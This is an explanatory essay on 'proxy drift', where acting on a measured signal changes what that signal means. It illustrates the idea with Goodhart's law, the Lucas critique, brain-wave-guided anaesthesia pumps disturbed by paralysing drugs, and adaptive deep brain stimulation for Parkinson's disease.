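# Proxy drift: when an adaptive system's interventions change the signals it measures

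## How acting on a system can change what its signal means

"Proxy drift" is a descriptive label for what happens when a system acts on a measured signal and, by doing so, changes how that signal relates to the hidden quantity it stands for. Economists discuss much the same problem as Goodhart's law or the Lucas critique, social scientists as Campbell's law, and machine-learning researchers as reward hacking. These terms overlap but don't mean exactly the same thing.

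Suppose a child has a fever. The parents want to know how the infection is going but can't see it, so they take the child's temperature. The infection is the *hidden state* and the thermometer reading is the *signal*, or proxy. If the reading is high, they give paracetamol, which is the *intervention*, and measure again a few hours later to decide whether to give more. This is a *closed loop*, because the reading determines the dose and the dose affects the next reading. But paracetamol lowers the temperature without treating the infection. A normal reading is decent evidence of recovery before any medicine, but much weaker evidence two hours after a dose, even though the thermometer is accurate both times.

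### A model with numbers

Let x be the severity of an illness, y the reading on an instrument and u the dose of a drug. The drug helps, but it also pushes the reading down by a path of its own:

x = 10 − u

y = x − u

With no drug, the reading equals the severity. Engineers who studied only untreated patients would conclude, correctly for those patients, that a reading of 4 means a severity of 4. Suppose that 4 is a safe level, and that they build a controller to raise the dose until y reaches 4. Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = 10 − 2u, so the controller stops at u = 3, where the reading is 4 but the severity is 7.

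| Dose u | Severity x | Reading y | Gap x − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | 6 |

Only half of the six-point fall in the reading reflects a fall in severity. The reading understates the severity by an amount equal to the dose, so larger doses make the error larger. Bringing the severity down to 4 would take a dose of 6, which would produce a reading of −2. A controller aiming for a reading of 4 would treat that as a gross overdose. The mistake can't be detected from the record of doses and readings, because a drug twice as strong with no direct effect on the instrument would produce the same record.

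The patient in this model does improve, with severity falling from 10 to 7. Drift is a change in what the reading means, and it can occur alongside real improvement. In the paracetamol case, severity would not improve. The first equation would be x = 10 at any dose, and the controller would stop at u = 6, with a reading of 4 but a severity of 10.

### Four routes to drift

The model contains one route, a *direct signal effect*, in which the intervention changes the signal without acting through the hidden state. For example, paracetamol can directly lower a thermometer reading. In the equations, this effect is the "− u" in the second line.

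In a *changed relation*, the intervention alters how the hidden state produces the signal, so the same state gives a different reading. For example, a drinker may judge their blood alcohol by how drunk they feel and use that to decide whether to keep drinking. As drinking builds up their tolerance, the same blood alcohol level makes them feel less drunk. The line between a changed relation and a direct signal effect is not always sharp, but in clear cases a direct effect adds something to the reading, while a changed relation alters how strongly the reading responds to the state.

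A *shortcut* is a way that a person, an organisation or a training algorithm finds to improve the signal without improving the hidden state. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) retells the story of Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for rats and then, as the corpses piled up, for rat tails only. Thousands of tails came in, but people also saw live rats without tails, and some residents began breeding rats.

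An intervention can also cause *outcome change*, which means it alters the recorded outcome later used to judge a prediction. For example, a forecaster warns of a flood, the town puts up barriers that keep the streets dry, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm.

Signals also lose their meaning for reasons unrelated to the system's actions. The spring in a kitchen scale weakens with age. A new strain of virus may cause less fever than the old one, making temperature a poorer guide to infection even in households without paracetamol. The test for distinguishing such cases from proxy drift is whether the relation would have changed if the system had never acted. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a post Mateusz wrote at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, makes a similar distinction. A "transfer failure" occurs when a causal model was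 right when someone learned it but the world has since changed. In a "non-interference failure", the model would still have been right if the person using it had not acted.

Recalibrating an aged scale fixes it, at least for a while, but recalibration is less straightforward when the interventions themselves cause the signal to drift. The new calibration leads to different interventions, and these can again change how the signal relates to what it is meant to measure.

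### Selection of errors

A signal can also mislead when nothing in the world has changed. Suppose a firm tests job applicants whose true skill is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The test adds a random error that is also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. About one applicant in sixty scores 130 or more. Applicants who score exactly 130 have a true skill of 115 on average, because high scores tend to include positive errors.

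The expected answer is 115. In general it is the average plus a fraction of the distance above the average, and the fraction is the variance of skill divided by the variance of skill plus the variance of error:

expected skill = 100 + (130 − 100) × 100 / (100 + 100) = 115

The test is unbiased over all applicants but overstates the ability of the top scorers, because high scores come partly from ability and partly from luck on the day, and a firm that picks high scores selects for both. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, treat this as the most basic way for a proxy to fail and hold that it affects every inexact measure. Selecting by score still helps, since an expected 115 is well above 100, but the firm gets less ability than the scores indicate, and the shortfall grows with the score.

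The dosing model fails with an intervention and no random error, while the hiring test fails with random error and no intervention that affects skill or scores. Repeating the measurement distinguishes the two problems. If the firm retests the people who scored 130 and the new errors are independent of the old, their average falls to about 115. If the controller reads its instrument again at the same dose, it gets 4 every time. Real loops can have both problems, as when a training procedure favours whichever outputs a learned score ranks highest and then produces more like them.

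### From Goodhart's law to proxy failure

In 1971 the Bank of England, where the economist Charles Goodhart worked, dropped direct limits on lending and began relying on interest rates instead. One of the Bank's arguments for the change was a fairly stable statistical relation that Goodhart and a colleague had found between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, which includes interest-bearing deposits. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) attributes much of the breakdown to the policy change itself. Banks, now free to compete, offered much better rates on large deposits, and some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed, which raises the money figures without any matching spending.

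Similar relations broke down in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure that the country's central bank had chosen as its main indicator. At a conference in Australia in 1975, Goodhart joked in a footnote that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down as soon as a government puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, is a later rewording.

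The episode is suggestive but not conclusive evidence. Narrow money, which the Bank was not relying on, kept to its old relation through the same upheavals, which supports the case. But critics at the time blamed lax policy, and broad money still had some use as a signal. It surged and retreated before inflation did, which British monetarists took as proof that it had been the right thing to watch all along.

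In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas explained how this problem arises. Economists at the time estimated a model's parameters from past data, then held them fixed while simulating different policies. Lucas objected that the parameters summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect policy to be. To put one of his examples in round numbers, suppose firms raise output only when prices rise faster than they expected, so that extra output, in per cent, is 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation). While inflation fluctuates around 2% and everyone expects 2%, a statistician will find a stable relationship: extra output = 0.5 × inflation − 1. A government that relies on this relationship and holds inflation at 6% will expect 2% more output, but the gain will be zero once firms have come to expect 6%.

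Lucas called such movement in the parameters "drift" and noted that some drift has other causes, such as technological change. He also granted that the models forecast well over the short run, but argued that this success was no evidence of how they would perform under a different policy. Likewise, in any closed loop, a signal can track its hidden state closely while the intervention keeps to its old pattern and stop tracking it when the pattern changes.

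By 2018, the term "Goodhart's law" covered so many kinds of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant sorted them into four types, building on an earlier list by Garrabrant. They use "regulator" to mean whoever acts on the measure.

| Type | What breaks the relation | Example | Does an intervention change what the signal means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking high scores also picks high errors | The applicant who scores 130 | No |
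| Extremal | Selection reaches values where the old relation no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low beyond its design speed | No |
| Causal | The regulator's own action alters the causal links | Windmills slow the wind that their builders had measured | Yes |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals responds to the measure | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones | Sometimes |

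Regressional and extremal failures need only selection. Causal failures always involve an intervention, and they can occur even when the regulator understood the original relation perfectly. A teacher who rewrites the grades changes only the measure, which is the most obvious form of a direct signal effect. The windmills are closer to outcome change, because the wind forecast was correct for a valley without windmills. Adversarial failures can involve intervention or only selection. The cobra breeders (whose story may be a legend) intervene in the supply of cobras, whereas a school that raises its results by admitting only strong test-takers is just selecting.

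Mateusz reads the regressional type differently, as a case where the intervention affects the measure directly as well as through the target. That would make it the same as a direct signal effect. This reading does not fit the hiring example, where choosing an applicant does not change the error in that applicant's test score. Merging the two types would also hide the fact that retesting exposes only one of them.

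John and colleagues proposed "proxy failure" as a common name for such problems in cases ranging from bounties and exam scores to peacock tails. They argue that pressure towards failure arises when rewards or selection depend on the proxy and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. Effort then shifts towards those ways, which are often easier, and sometimes away from work that served the goal but that the proxy did not capture. They concede that the link between complexity and failure still needs rigorous testing, and that the pressure does not always lead to failure. Some biological signals, for example, are hard to fake because the quality they indicate produces them.

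These changes can happen without anyone cheating. John and colleagues' main example is addiction, where dopamine is one of the brain's proxies for the value of an action. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine signalling without providing the benefits it normally tracks, which is a direct signal effect in the terms used above. With repeated use, they also dull the response to dopamine, which is a changed relation.

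In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth uses a toy case to show that whether proxy failure does harm depends on the starting point. Suppose only happiness and beauty matter, they count equally, and resources are limited. Maximising happiness alone yields about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss for someone who began with 3 units of each but a small gain for someone who began with 2 of each.

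*Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems* (Pernu, 2024), a commentary on the 2023 paper, starts from adaptive control, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a target under uncertain or changing conditions. Pernu argues that proxy failure involves two adaptive controllers joined by a feedback loop, because the target also adjusts to the controller. Which of them has "failed" then depends on whose goals one adopts. For example, an addict's dopamine system is working as it should when judged by its own goals.

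This account describes shortcuts well and explains why they tend to come back after each repair, but it is too narrow to cover drift in general. Pernu explicitly excludes cases where a signal merely fails and requires a target that adapts. Drift can also occur when the target does not adapt. For example, an infection does not adapt to paracetamol, and in the dosing model both equations stay fixed while the controller settles on the wrong dose.

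## Anaesthesia guided by a brain-wave index

A patient under general anaesthesia should feel and remember nothing, but an anaesthetist cannot observe consciousness directly. A patient who woke up would normally move, but many operations also require a drug that paralyses the muscles, so a patient can lie awake without being able to show it. Sandhu and Dash (2009), in *Awareness During Anaesthesia*, estimate that one or two in every thousand patients later recall part of their operation.

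The bispectral index (BIS) is the most thoroughly studied substitute for observing consciousness directly. Electrodes on the forehead pick up small voltages, and a monitor turns them into a number from 0 (no detectable brain activity) to 100 (fully awake). Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. Here, consciousness is the hidden state, the index is the signal and the anaesthetic is the intervention.

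### How muscle activity enters the index

The electrodes are meant to record the brain's electrical activity, the electroencephalogram (EEG), but they also sit directly over the forehead muscles. Even in someone lying still with closed eyes, those muscles can produce a larger signal than the brain. According to *Counting the waves* (Schuller and Ly, 2025), an introduction to these monitors for anaesthetists, the muscles supply more than 90% of the power above 30 hertz in an awake person.

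One of the main ingredients of BIS compares a band of fast activity with a slower one:

beta ratio = log (power at 30–47 Hz ÷ power at 11–20 Hz)

Under propofol, a common intravenous anaesthetic, the muscles slacken and the slower brain waves grow, so the ratio falls. A fall is ambiguous, however, because muscle activity contributes to the signal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an awake person's signal has 10 units of power in each band, and muscle supplies 9 of the 10 units in the upper band. The ratio is 10/10, and its base-10 logarithm is 0. An anaesthetic that cuts the upper band to 2 units and doubles the lower band to 20 brings the logarithm to −1. A paralysing drug that removes the 9 units of muscle activity and does nothing to the brain leaves a ratio of 1/10, so the logarithm is also −1.

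The monitor blends this ratio with two others. At the deepest levels it uses only the suppression ratio, which is the percentage of the past 63 seconds in which the EEG was nearly flat. When the suppression ratio is above 50%, the formula is BIS = 50 − (suppression ratio ÷ 2), so a trace that is nearly flat 80% of the time gives a BIS of 10.

The designers chose the blend that best fitted their development data, and researchers have typically calibrated it between wakefulness and loss of consciousness without paralysing drugs. In people who can move, slack muscles are fair evidence of anaesthesia. The fit was still loose, as some people in the original calibration study did not respond to a voice at a BIS of 75 while others still responded at 51. That spread is ordinary imprecision and would exist even if the index had no influence on the dose.

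### How a pump sets the dose

CONCERT-CL, an infusion system from the Chinese company Veryark, automatically adjusts the dose of propofol in response to BIS. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015) describe how it works in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*. The system reads BIS every five seconds and averages the readings over three minutes. Each range of averages corresponds to a target concentration of propofol, which the system converts into a pumping rate using a model of how the body dilutes and clears the drug. If BIS stays outside 45 to 55 for about three minutes, the system changes the target concentration for each range until BIS returns to 45 to 55. An anaesthetist chooses the starting dose and can take over at any time.

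In the trial, the same machine ran a second loop for rocuronium, a paralysing drug. This loop stimulated a nerve, measured the twitches of a thumb muscle and gave more rocuronium as the twitches returned. It therefore suppressed muscle activity while the first loop dosed propofol using an index that partly depends on muscle activity.

### Paralysing people who are awake

In 2013 the anaesthetist Peter Schuller and colleagues in Cairns, Australia, measured how paralysis alone affects the index, and published the results in 2015. They recruited ten healthy volunteers and gave none of them an anaesthetic. According to the study's registration, ANZCTR's *B-AWAKE* (2013), they planned to record each person for five minutes without drugs and then inject 1.5 mg/kg of suxamethonium, a short-acting paralysing drug. At least two weeks later the same person would receive 0.7 mg/kg of rocuronium, followed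 by sugammadex to reverse it.

According to the blog post *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, the volunteers were anaesthesia providers. An inflated cuff kept the paralysing drug out of one arm, so they could answer questions with hand signals while the rest of the body was limp. Two versions of the BIS monitor ran alongside a conventional 22-channel EEG.

After both drugs, the index dropped at once to around 80, then fell sharply again several minutes later. The median was 66 after suxamethonium and 73 after rocuronium, according to the follow-up post, *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*. The lowest readings on the two monitors were 44 and 47, and some volunteers spent several minutes below 60. The index recovered only after movement returned. The conventional EEG lost its traces of muscle and eye movement but otherwise looked unchanged.

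This is a very clear demonstration of a direct signal effect, because the hand signals showed that the hidden state had not changed. An experiment in 2003 had suggested the same effect. Three researchers paralysed themselves and saw BIS fall to between 9 and 64, but they used an early version of the monitor and did not keep the raw EEG.

At an index of 66 or 73, the pump would still give more propofol, though those values would indicate light sedation rather than full consciousness. At 47 it would keep the dose unchanged, and at 44 it would start to reduce it. Averaging the index over three minutes gives little protection against a dip that lasts several minutes.

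Other monitors have the same weakness. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery replayed the 2013 recordings to a competing device in *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* (2023). Its State Entropy index, which its developers had expected to be unaffected by muscle activity, fell below 60 in eight of nine rocuronium trials and nine of ten suxamethonium trials. They then replayed the recordings to a third device in *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (2025). Its consciousness index fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials, and 42% of all its values during paralysis were below that level. Because the recordings came from the same ten volunteers, the two studies show that the problem affects more monitors but don't add evidence from more people.

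Researchers in Adelaide recorded six other volunteers between 2006 and 2008, and those recordings provide an independent check. In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues trained classifiers to tell ordinary wakefulness from sedation under paralysis, then applied them to recordings of people who were awake but paralysed. A classifier based on signal complexity was nearly perfect on the usual comparison but labelled every stretch of awake paralysis as unaware. One based on alpha waves, whose frequencies (8 to 13 hertz) are below most muscle activity, labelled 93% of the stretches correctly. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only six people (the 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%), and alpha waves respond differently to different anaesthetics.

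### Why the error depends on how awake the patient is

*Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* disputes the conclusion that BIS needs muscle activity, citing a researcher who reverse-engineered the algorithm and found no step that deliberately uses muscle activity. That may be right, but a ratio built on the 30–47 hertz band includes muscle activity even if no one intended it to.

The post's other point is stronger. In two studies of people under propofol with a BIS between 40 and 50, the paralysing drug mivacurium had little or no effect on the index, probably because anaesthesia had already relaxed their muscles and left little muscle activity for the drug to remove. Rocuronium therefore probably causes little error when a pump holds a well-anaesthetised patient at 50.

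If propofol stops reaching the patient, for instance because a tube comes loose, the patient may wake up. Without paralysis, waking would raise the index by 50 points, from about 45 to about 95. If the medians from the volunteers are a fair guide, a paralysed patient's index would rise by only 21 to 28 points. Paralysis thus lowers the reading in someone who is awake. It also changes the relation between the index and consciousness across the whole range, making the index much less sensitive to waking in the emergency for which people most want it.

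Reversing the paralysis raises BIS. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of neuromuscular blockade reversal on bispectral index and frontal electromyogram*, kept 57 patients on a steady dose of desflurane, an inhaled anaesthetic, and gave each one of three reversal drugs at the end of surgery. Median BIS rose by 14 to 18 points, depending on the drug. BIS was above 60 in no patients before reversal and in 27 afterwards. A controller still running then would have given more anaesthetic.

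It is unclear whether doing so would have been wrong. Kim and colleagues could not tell whether the returning muscle signal had raised the number by itself, or whether sensors in the recovering muscles had stimulated the brain and actually lightened the anaesthesia. Their result is also hard to reconcile with the mivacurium studies, because restoring muscle function should matter little if anaesthesia has already suppressed muscle activity. Their patients were on fairly light doses, which may explain some of the difference.

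### Other drugs in the same operation

Suxamethonium lowers the index in awake people but can raise it in anaesthetised people, because it makes the muscles twitch before it paralyses them. Choi, Na and colleagues (2017), in *Suxamethonium induces a prompt increase in the bispectral index*, gave it to 63 patients under propofol and remifentanil, an opioid painkiller. Mean BIS rose from 48.5 to 69.3, and 51 of the patients went above 60. None later reported having been awake, although memory is an imperfect test of that. A controller would have given more propofol to patients who apparently did not need it. The spike is short, so three-minute averaging would reduce the error.

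People also make this mistake. Choi and colleagues report the same jump before caesarean sections. The usual practice is to insert the breathing tube quickly, but they delayed this and ventilated the women by mask until the index fell.

Ketamine, which anaesthetists often add as a painkiller, causes a longer disturbance. In *Effect of Ketamine on the Bispectral Index*, Linassi, Troyas and colleagues (2024) studied 14 women having breast surgery without any paralysing drug. They held propofol and remifentanil constant and gave about 0.57 mg/kg of ketamine. Median BIS rose from 35.6 to a peak of 71.5 about 16 minutes after ketamine reached its target concentration. Because ketamine adds to propofol's effect on consciousness, the review *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* warns that anaesthesia may deepen while the index rises. A controller would respond to the rise as if the patient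 were waking and add propofol, and a three-minute average would not filter out a change that lasts this long. However, Linassi and colleagues had no separate measure of depth, so their data do not show whether anaesthesia deepened. Smaller doses, around 0.2 mg/kg, may leave the index unchanged.

Remifentanil can change the EEG without changing the index. In *Remifentanil Alleviates Propofol-Induced Burst Suppression without Affecting Bispectral Index in Female Patients* (2019), Jung, Yang and colleagues kept 65 women unconscious on a fixed concentration of propofol and gave them either remifentanil or saline. After ten minutes, 8 of the 32 women on saline showed burst suppression, a pattern of flat stretches in the EEG that often indicates very deep anaesthesia, compared with 2 of the 33 on remifentanil. BIS did not differ between the groups, probably because the flat stretches were too brief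 to affect its calculation.

A controller would have done nothing in either group. That may have been right, since nobody knows whether less burst suppression meant lighter unconsciousness. But some researchers have linked even small amounts of burst suppression to confusion after surgery, and a pump controlled by BIS alone cannot respond to them.

### Trials that score the pump by its own index

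Liu and colleagues randomised 180 surgical patients at three Chinese hospitals and analysed 175. In one group the pump adjusted propofol automatically. In the other, anaesthetists adjusted it by hand, also aiming for a BIS of about 50. The main outcome was a "global score", for which lower is better:

global score = (median error + wobble) ÷ share of time with BIS between 40 and 60

The error is the percentage difference between BIS and its set value, and wobble is how much that error varies within a patient. The pump scored 22.2 and the anaesthetists scored 27.2. The pump kept BIS between 40 and 60 for 84.1% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the anaesthetists. It changed the propofol setting about 32 times an hour, while the anaesthetists changed it 7 times.

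Hua, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, tested the same system on 120 children aged one to six. Their main outcome was the share of time the index was between 40 and 60, which was 79.9% with the pump and 73.6% by hand. The pump also cut the time above 60 from about 10% to 5%, which they suggest may help prevent awareness.

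That inference holds only if BIS kept its meaning, and neither score can show whether it did, because both are calculated only from BIS readings. The controller in the earlier dosing model, which kept its instrument's reading at 4 while the illness stayed at 7, would have scored perfectly on such measures. The trials do establish that the pump holds the index steadier than a busy person can, which is useful if the index is accurate.

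Both trials also recorded a measure outside the loop, the time until doctors could remove the breathing tube. It was nearly the same in both groups, at about 9 minutes in the adults and 20 in the children, which counts against gross overdosing by the pump. But it is weak evidence about drift, because both groups in each trial received rocuronium and both followed BIS, so an error in the index would have affected them alike and largely cancelled out of the comparison. The trials were also too small to show much about awareness. At a rate of one or two cases per thousand, fewer than one case would be expected among 175 adults.

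### Evidence from patients' memories

A better test is to ask patients after the operation what they remember. Their answers are an audit measure, a separate measurement of the hidden state, one the loop does not act on. The B-Aware trial did this with about 2,500 patients at high risk of awareness. Sandhu and Dash report that 0.17% of patients recalled something when anaesthetists had a BIS monitor, against 0.91% under routine care. If the groups were equal in size, that is roughly 2 patients against 11.

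This is the best reply to the paralysis experiments, because monitoring the index appeared to prevent most cases of awareness in the patients most at risk, whatever effect muscle activity has on it. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* counts at least six clinical trials in which BIS monitoring reduced awareness, and notes that they allowed paralysing drugs. However, Sandhu and Dash also cite a comparison that found no significant difference (0.18% with BIS and 0.10% without). The B-Aware result also rests on few cases, and one patient was fully aware although the index never went above 55.

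Later trials compared BIS with a stronger alternative, the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath. B-Unaware randomly assigned 2,000 high-risk patients to guidance by one or the other. Awareness occurred even when both measures were within their target ranges, and the investigators did not recommend using BIS routinely. Schuller and Ly count three cases of awareness with a BIS below 60 in B-Unaware and five in a subsequent trial, BAG-RECALL.

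These trials do not overturn B-Aware. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* objects that neither had a group under ordinary care, so both methods might be better than routine practice. The trials do weaken the case that the benefit comes from measuring the brain, because a gas reading indicates only how much drug is present. Paralysis cannot alter that reading, but it cannot guide a propofol pump, which delivers its drug into a vein.

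B-Aware tested BIS as an extra number for anaesthetists who could also check the drug supply, the blood pressure and the EEG trace; it did not test a pump. Schuller and Ly accept BIS as an alarm on top of a dose that already includes a safety margin, since an alarm that works only some of the time may still be better than none. They reject it as the main guide to dosing, because an anaesthetist or a pump that cuts the dose whenever the index looks low uses up that margin. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* calls for a trial comparing awareness with and without BIS in patients who stay deeply paralysed throughout. Sugammadex, which can quickly reverse even deep paralysis, has made such a trial practical.

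## Brain stimulation guided by the rhythms it suppresses

In Parkinson's disease, brain cells that make dopamine die, and movement becomes slow and stiff, often with a tremor. The drug levodopa replaces the missing dopamine, but its level rises and falls with every dose. Slowness (bradykinesia) returns as a dose wears off. When the level peaks, many long-treated patients have movements they can't control (dyskinesia).

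When tablets no longer give steady relief, surgeons can place fine wires deep in the brain, most often in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. A stimulator in the chest sends electrical pulses down the wires, typically about 130 a second. Conventional deep brain stimulation stays at the same strength until someone reprograms it. Adaptive stimulation raises and lowers the strength automatically as the patient's need changes.

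The hidden state here is how badly the disease is impairing movement at a given moment. A neurologist can rate this in an examination, but an implant has to infer it, usually from brain activity recorded through the same wires that deliver the treatment. Stimulation suppresses the activity that the device measures, so an adaptive stimulator disturbs its own signal. In anaesthesia, by contrast, the clearest disturbance of the index came from a paralysing drug that the propofol loop did not control.

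### Why beta power became the signal

The wires pick up the combined voltage of many nearby neurons. In patients who have stopped their medication, this voltage usually contains a strong rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second, the beta band. *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (Little, Pogosyan and colleagues, 2014) gives the main reasons for using this rhythm to guide stimulation. Levodopa and stimulation both suppress it in proportion to the patient's improvement, it persists for years, and a device can record it without extra electrodes.

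Beta power is only a partial measure of symptoms. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, estimate that it accounts for only 17% to 20% of the differences in motor severity between patients, and it does not reflect tremor. Patients can also learn to lower it through training. The low percentage matters less for a controller, which only needs beta to rise and fall with one person's symptoms.

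The rhythm's frequency can also change. Behnke, Peach and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐Term Stability of Spatial Distribution and Peak Dynamics of Subthalamic Beta Power*, followed 33 patients for up to 44 months after surgery, recording them with both medication and stimulation off. In the first three months, the frequency of the strongest beta peak shifted by more than 5 Hz in 17 of 30 brain hemispheres. A commercial stimulator typically monitors a band 5 Hz wide, so a shift of that size moves the peak outside the band. The brain's recovery from the operation probably explains much of this, since the signal was steadier later on. A clinician can correct for the shift by recalibrating the stimulator.

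### How a controller uses it

A single-threshold controller switches stimulation on and off quickly. In Little and colleagues' version, a computer filters the recording around the patient's beta peak, smooths it over 0.4 seconds and compares the result with a preset level. When beta rises above that level, the stimulator ramps up over a quarter of a second to a fixed voltage and stays there until beta drops below the level again. The aim is to shorten the long bursts of beta that accompany slowness.

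A dual-threshold controller is slower and is designed to follow the rise and fall of levodopa over the day. It increases stimulation while beta is above an upper threshold, reduces it while beta is below a lower one, and otherwise keeps it constant. In a recent trial, increases took 2.5 minutes and decreases took 5 minutes, according to *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024).

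Little and colleagues tested the fast switch in the week after surgery, while the wires were still accessible from outside the head. It cut stimulation time by more than half, and raters who didn't know which treatment they were watching scored the patients' movement 27% better than under continuous stimulation. Stimulation at random times produced no significant improvement in the blinded scores. Beta was therefore a useful guide to when to stimulate, at least during short tests in hospital.

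The same experiments turned up two warnings. The first was that the device sometimes triggered itself. Switching the stimulator on or off creates an electrical disturbance, and in a few cases enough of it leaked into the beta band to raise the reading and set off more stimulation. This is a direct signal effect like paracetamol's, except that it raises the reading instead of lowering it. It is fairly harmless, since the patient ends up with conventional continuous stimulation, and the team could stop it by lowering the voltage or raising the threshold.

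The other warning is harder to interpret. Time on stimulation tended to fall as a test went on, although the threshold stayed the same. The benefit may have been building up, so that patients needed less stimulation, or stimulation may have been suppressing beta more than it was relieving symptoms. A record of only beta and stimulation can't distinguish between these explanations.

False readings also occur outside the laboratory. Heartbeats and body movements can contaminate the beta band. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch and colleagues (2025) had to deal with artefacts that made a commercial dual-threshold device adapt wrongly, but six of their eight patients chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

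### Rhythm and background

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested the propofol pump, studied whether stimulation changes what brain signals indicate in daily life. For *Device-embedded accelerometry complements neural signals for tracking parkinsonian motor states*, they recorded 11 patients at home on their usual medication. Investigational implants recorded from the subthalamic nucleus and from the surface of the brain over the cortical areas for movement and touch. The team collected 986 hours of recordings before stimulation began and 915 hours at least five months after it began, counting each side of the brain separately. Two patients contributed no hours with stimulation.

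The patients wore a sensor on each wrist that scored slowness and dyskinesia every two minutes. Liu and colleagues matched each wrist's scores with signals from the opposite side of the brain, which controls that arm. They discarded data from long periods of stillness, when the wearer was probably asleep.

They also split the brain signal into two parts. A graph of its power at each frequency looks like a downward slope with a few bumps. The bumps are *periodic* power, which comes from neurons firing together in a rhythm. The slope is *aperiodic* power, which is present at all frequencies and probably reflects neurons firing out of step. Software estimates the slope by fitting a formula and treats what rises above it as periodic:

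log (aperiodic power) = offset − exponent × log (frequency)

Total beta power, the usual control signal, includes both the slope and the bump. In the subthalamic nucleus, the bump grew and the slope sank when patients became slower. Before stimulation, periodic power in the low beta band (15 to 20 Hz) had an average correlation of 0.26 with slowness, while total power in the same band had a correlation of −0.08. Total power was therefore close to useless as a guide to slowness in these recordings.

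An example with invented numbers shows how this happens and why stimulation could make it worse. Suppose stimulation removes four-fifths of the bump but doesn't change the slope.

| Stimulation | Patient's state | Slope | Bump | Total beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Moving well | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Off | Slow | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| On | Moving well | 10 | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| On | Slow | 7 | 1 | 8 |

With stimulation off, the total is the same in both states. With it on, the total is lower when the patient is slow, so a controller that treats low beta as a sign of good movement would reduce the stimulation when the patient needs more. Real stimulation also affects the slope to some degree, and Liu and colleagues do not report such a clear reversal. But the calculation shows that a treatment can change what a mixed signal indicates just by suppressing one of its components.

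### What changed under stimulation

Adaptive stimulation most needs the periodic beta signal in the subthalamic nucleus, but that signal's link to symptoms weakened markedly once stimulation was on. The correlation also had the opposite sign from the rest in more hemispheres than when stimulation was off. The link between symptoms and aperiodic activity in the cortex weakened too. Symptoms' links to aperiodic activity in the subthalamic nucleus, periodic activity in the cortex, and coherence (how closely the rhythms at the two sites keep in step) were comparatively stable.

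Liu and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict the wrist sensors' slowness scores. They evaluated the models by R-squared, the share of the variation in the scores that a model accounts for. The models could also use data from an accelerometer, a movement sensor, inside the chest implant.

| Signals used | R-squared before stimulation | R-squared during stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Subthalamic nucleus | 0.17 | 0.11 |
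| Cortex | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Both brain sites | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Chest accelerometer | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| All of these | 0.29 | 0.25 or 0.28 |

For the full model, Liu and colleagues describe a fall from 0.292 to 0.247, but their results table gives 0.280 instead of 0.247. The overall loss is modest either way. The subthalamic signal on its own lost about a third of its predictive value, but the cortical signals compensated for this in the full model. A commercial device has no electrodes on the cortex, so it would lack that compensation. Prediction of dyskinesia from all the signals hardly changed, at about 0.35 before stimulation and 0.34 during it, although the subthalamic signal again did worse.

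The most plausible explanation for the weaker correlation is that stimulation flattens the beta rhythm, so the same change in slowness produces a smaller change in beta. Because stimulation treats the disease, slowness may also vary less, which would weaken its correlation with any signal even if the relation between them hadn't changed. That can't be the whole explanation, because the cortical rhythm and the accelerometer remained linked to the same scores. Time since surgery also differed between the two sets of recordings, but the healing that Behnke and colleagues saw made beta peaks stronger, so it would more likely have improved the signal than degraded it.

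The R-squared figures may understate the practical problem. Liu and colleagues trained separate models on recordings with and without stimulation, so the figures measure how much information each signal still contains. A device that kept its old calibration after stimulation began could do worse than the models trained on recordings with stimulation. Liu and colleagues suggest using a separate model for each condition.

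The study used continuous stimulation that did not adjust in response to beta. It therefore shows an intervention altering a signal, which is one half of the loop, but it does not show that a loop drives the drift or that patients get the wrong dose as a result. An adaptive stimulator changes its strength all day, and the relation between beta and symptoms might keep changing with it.

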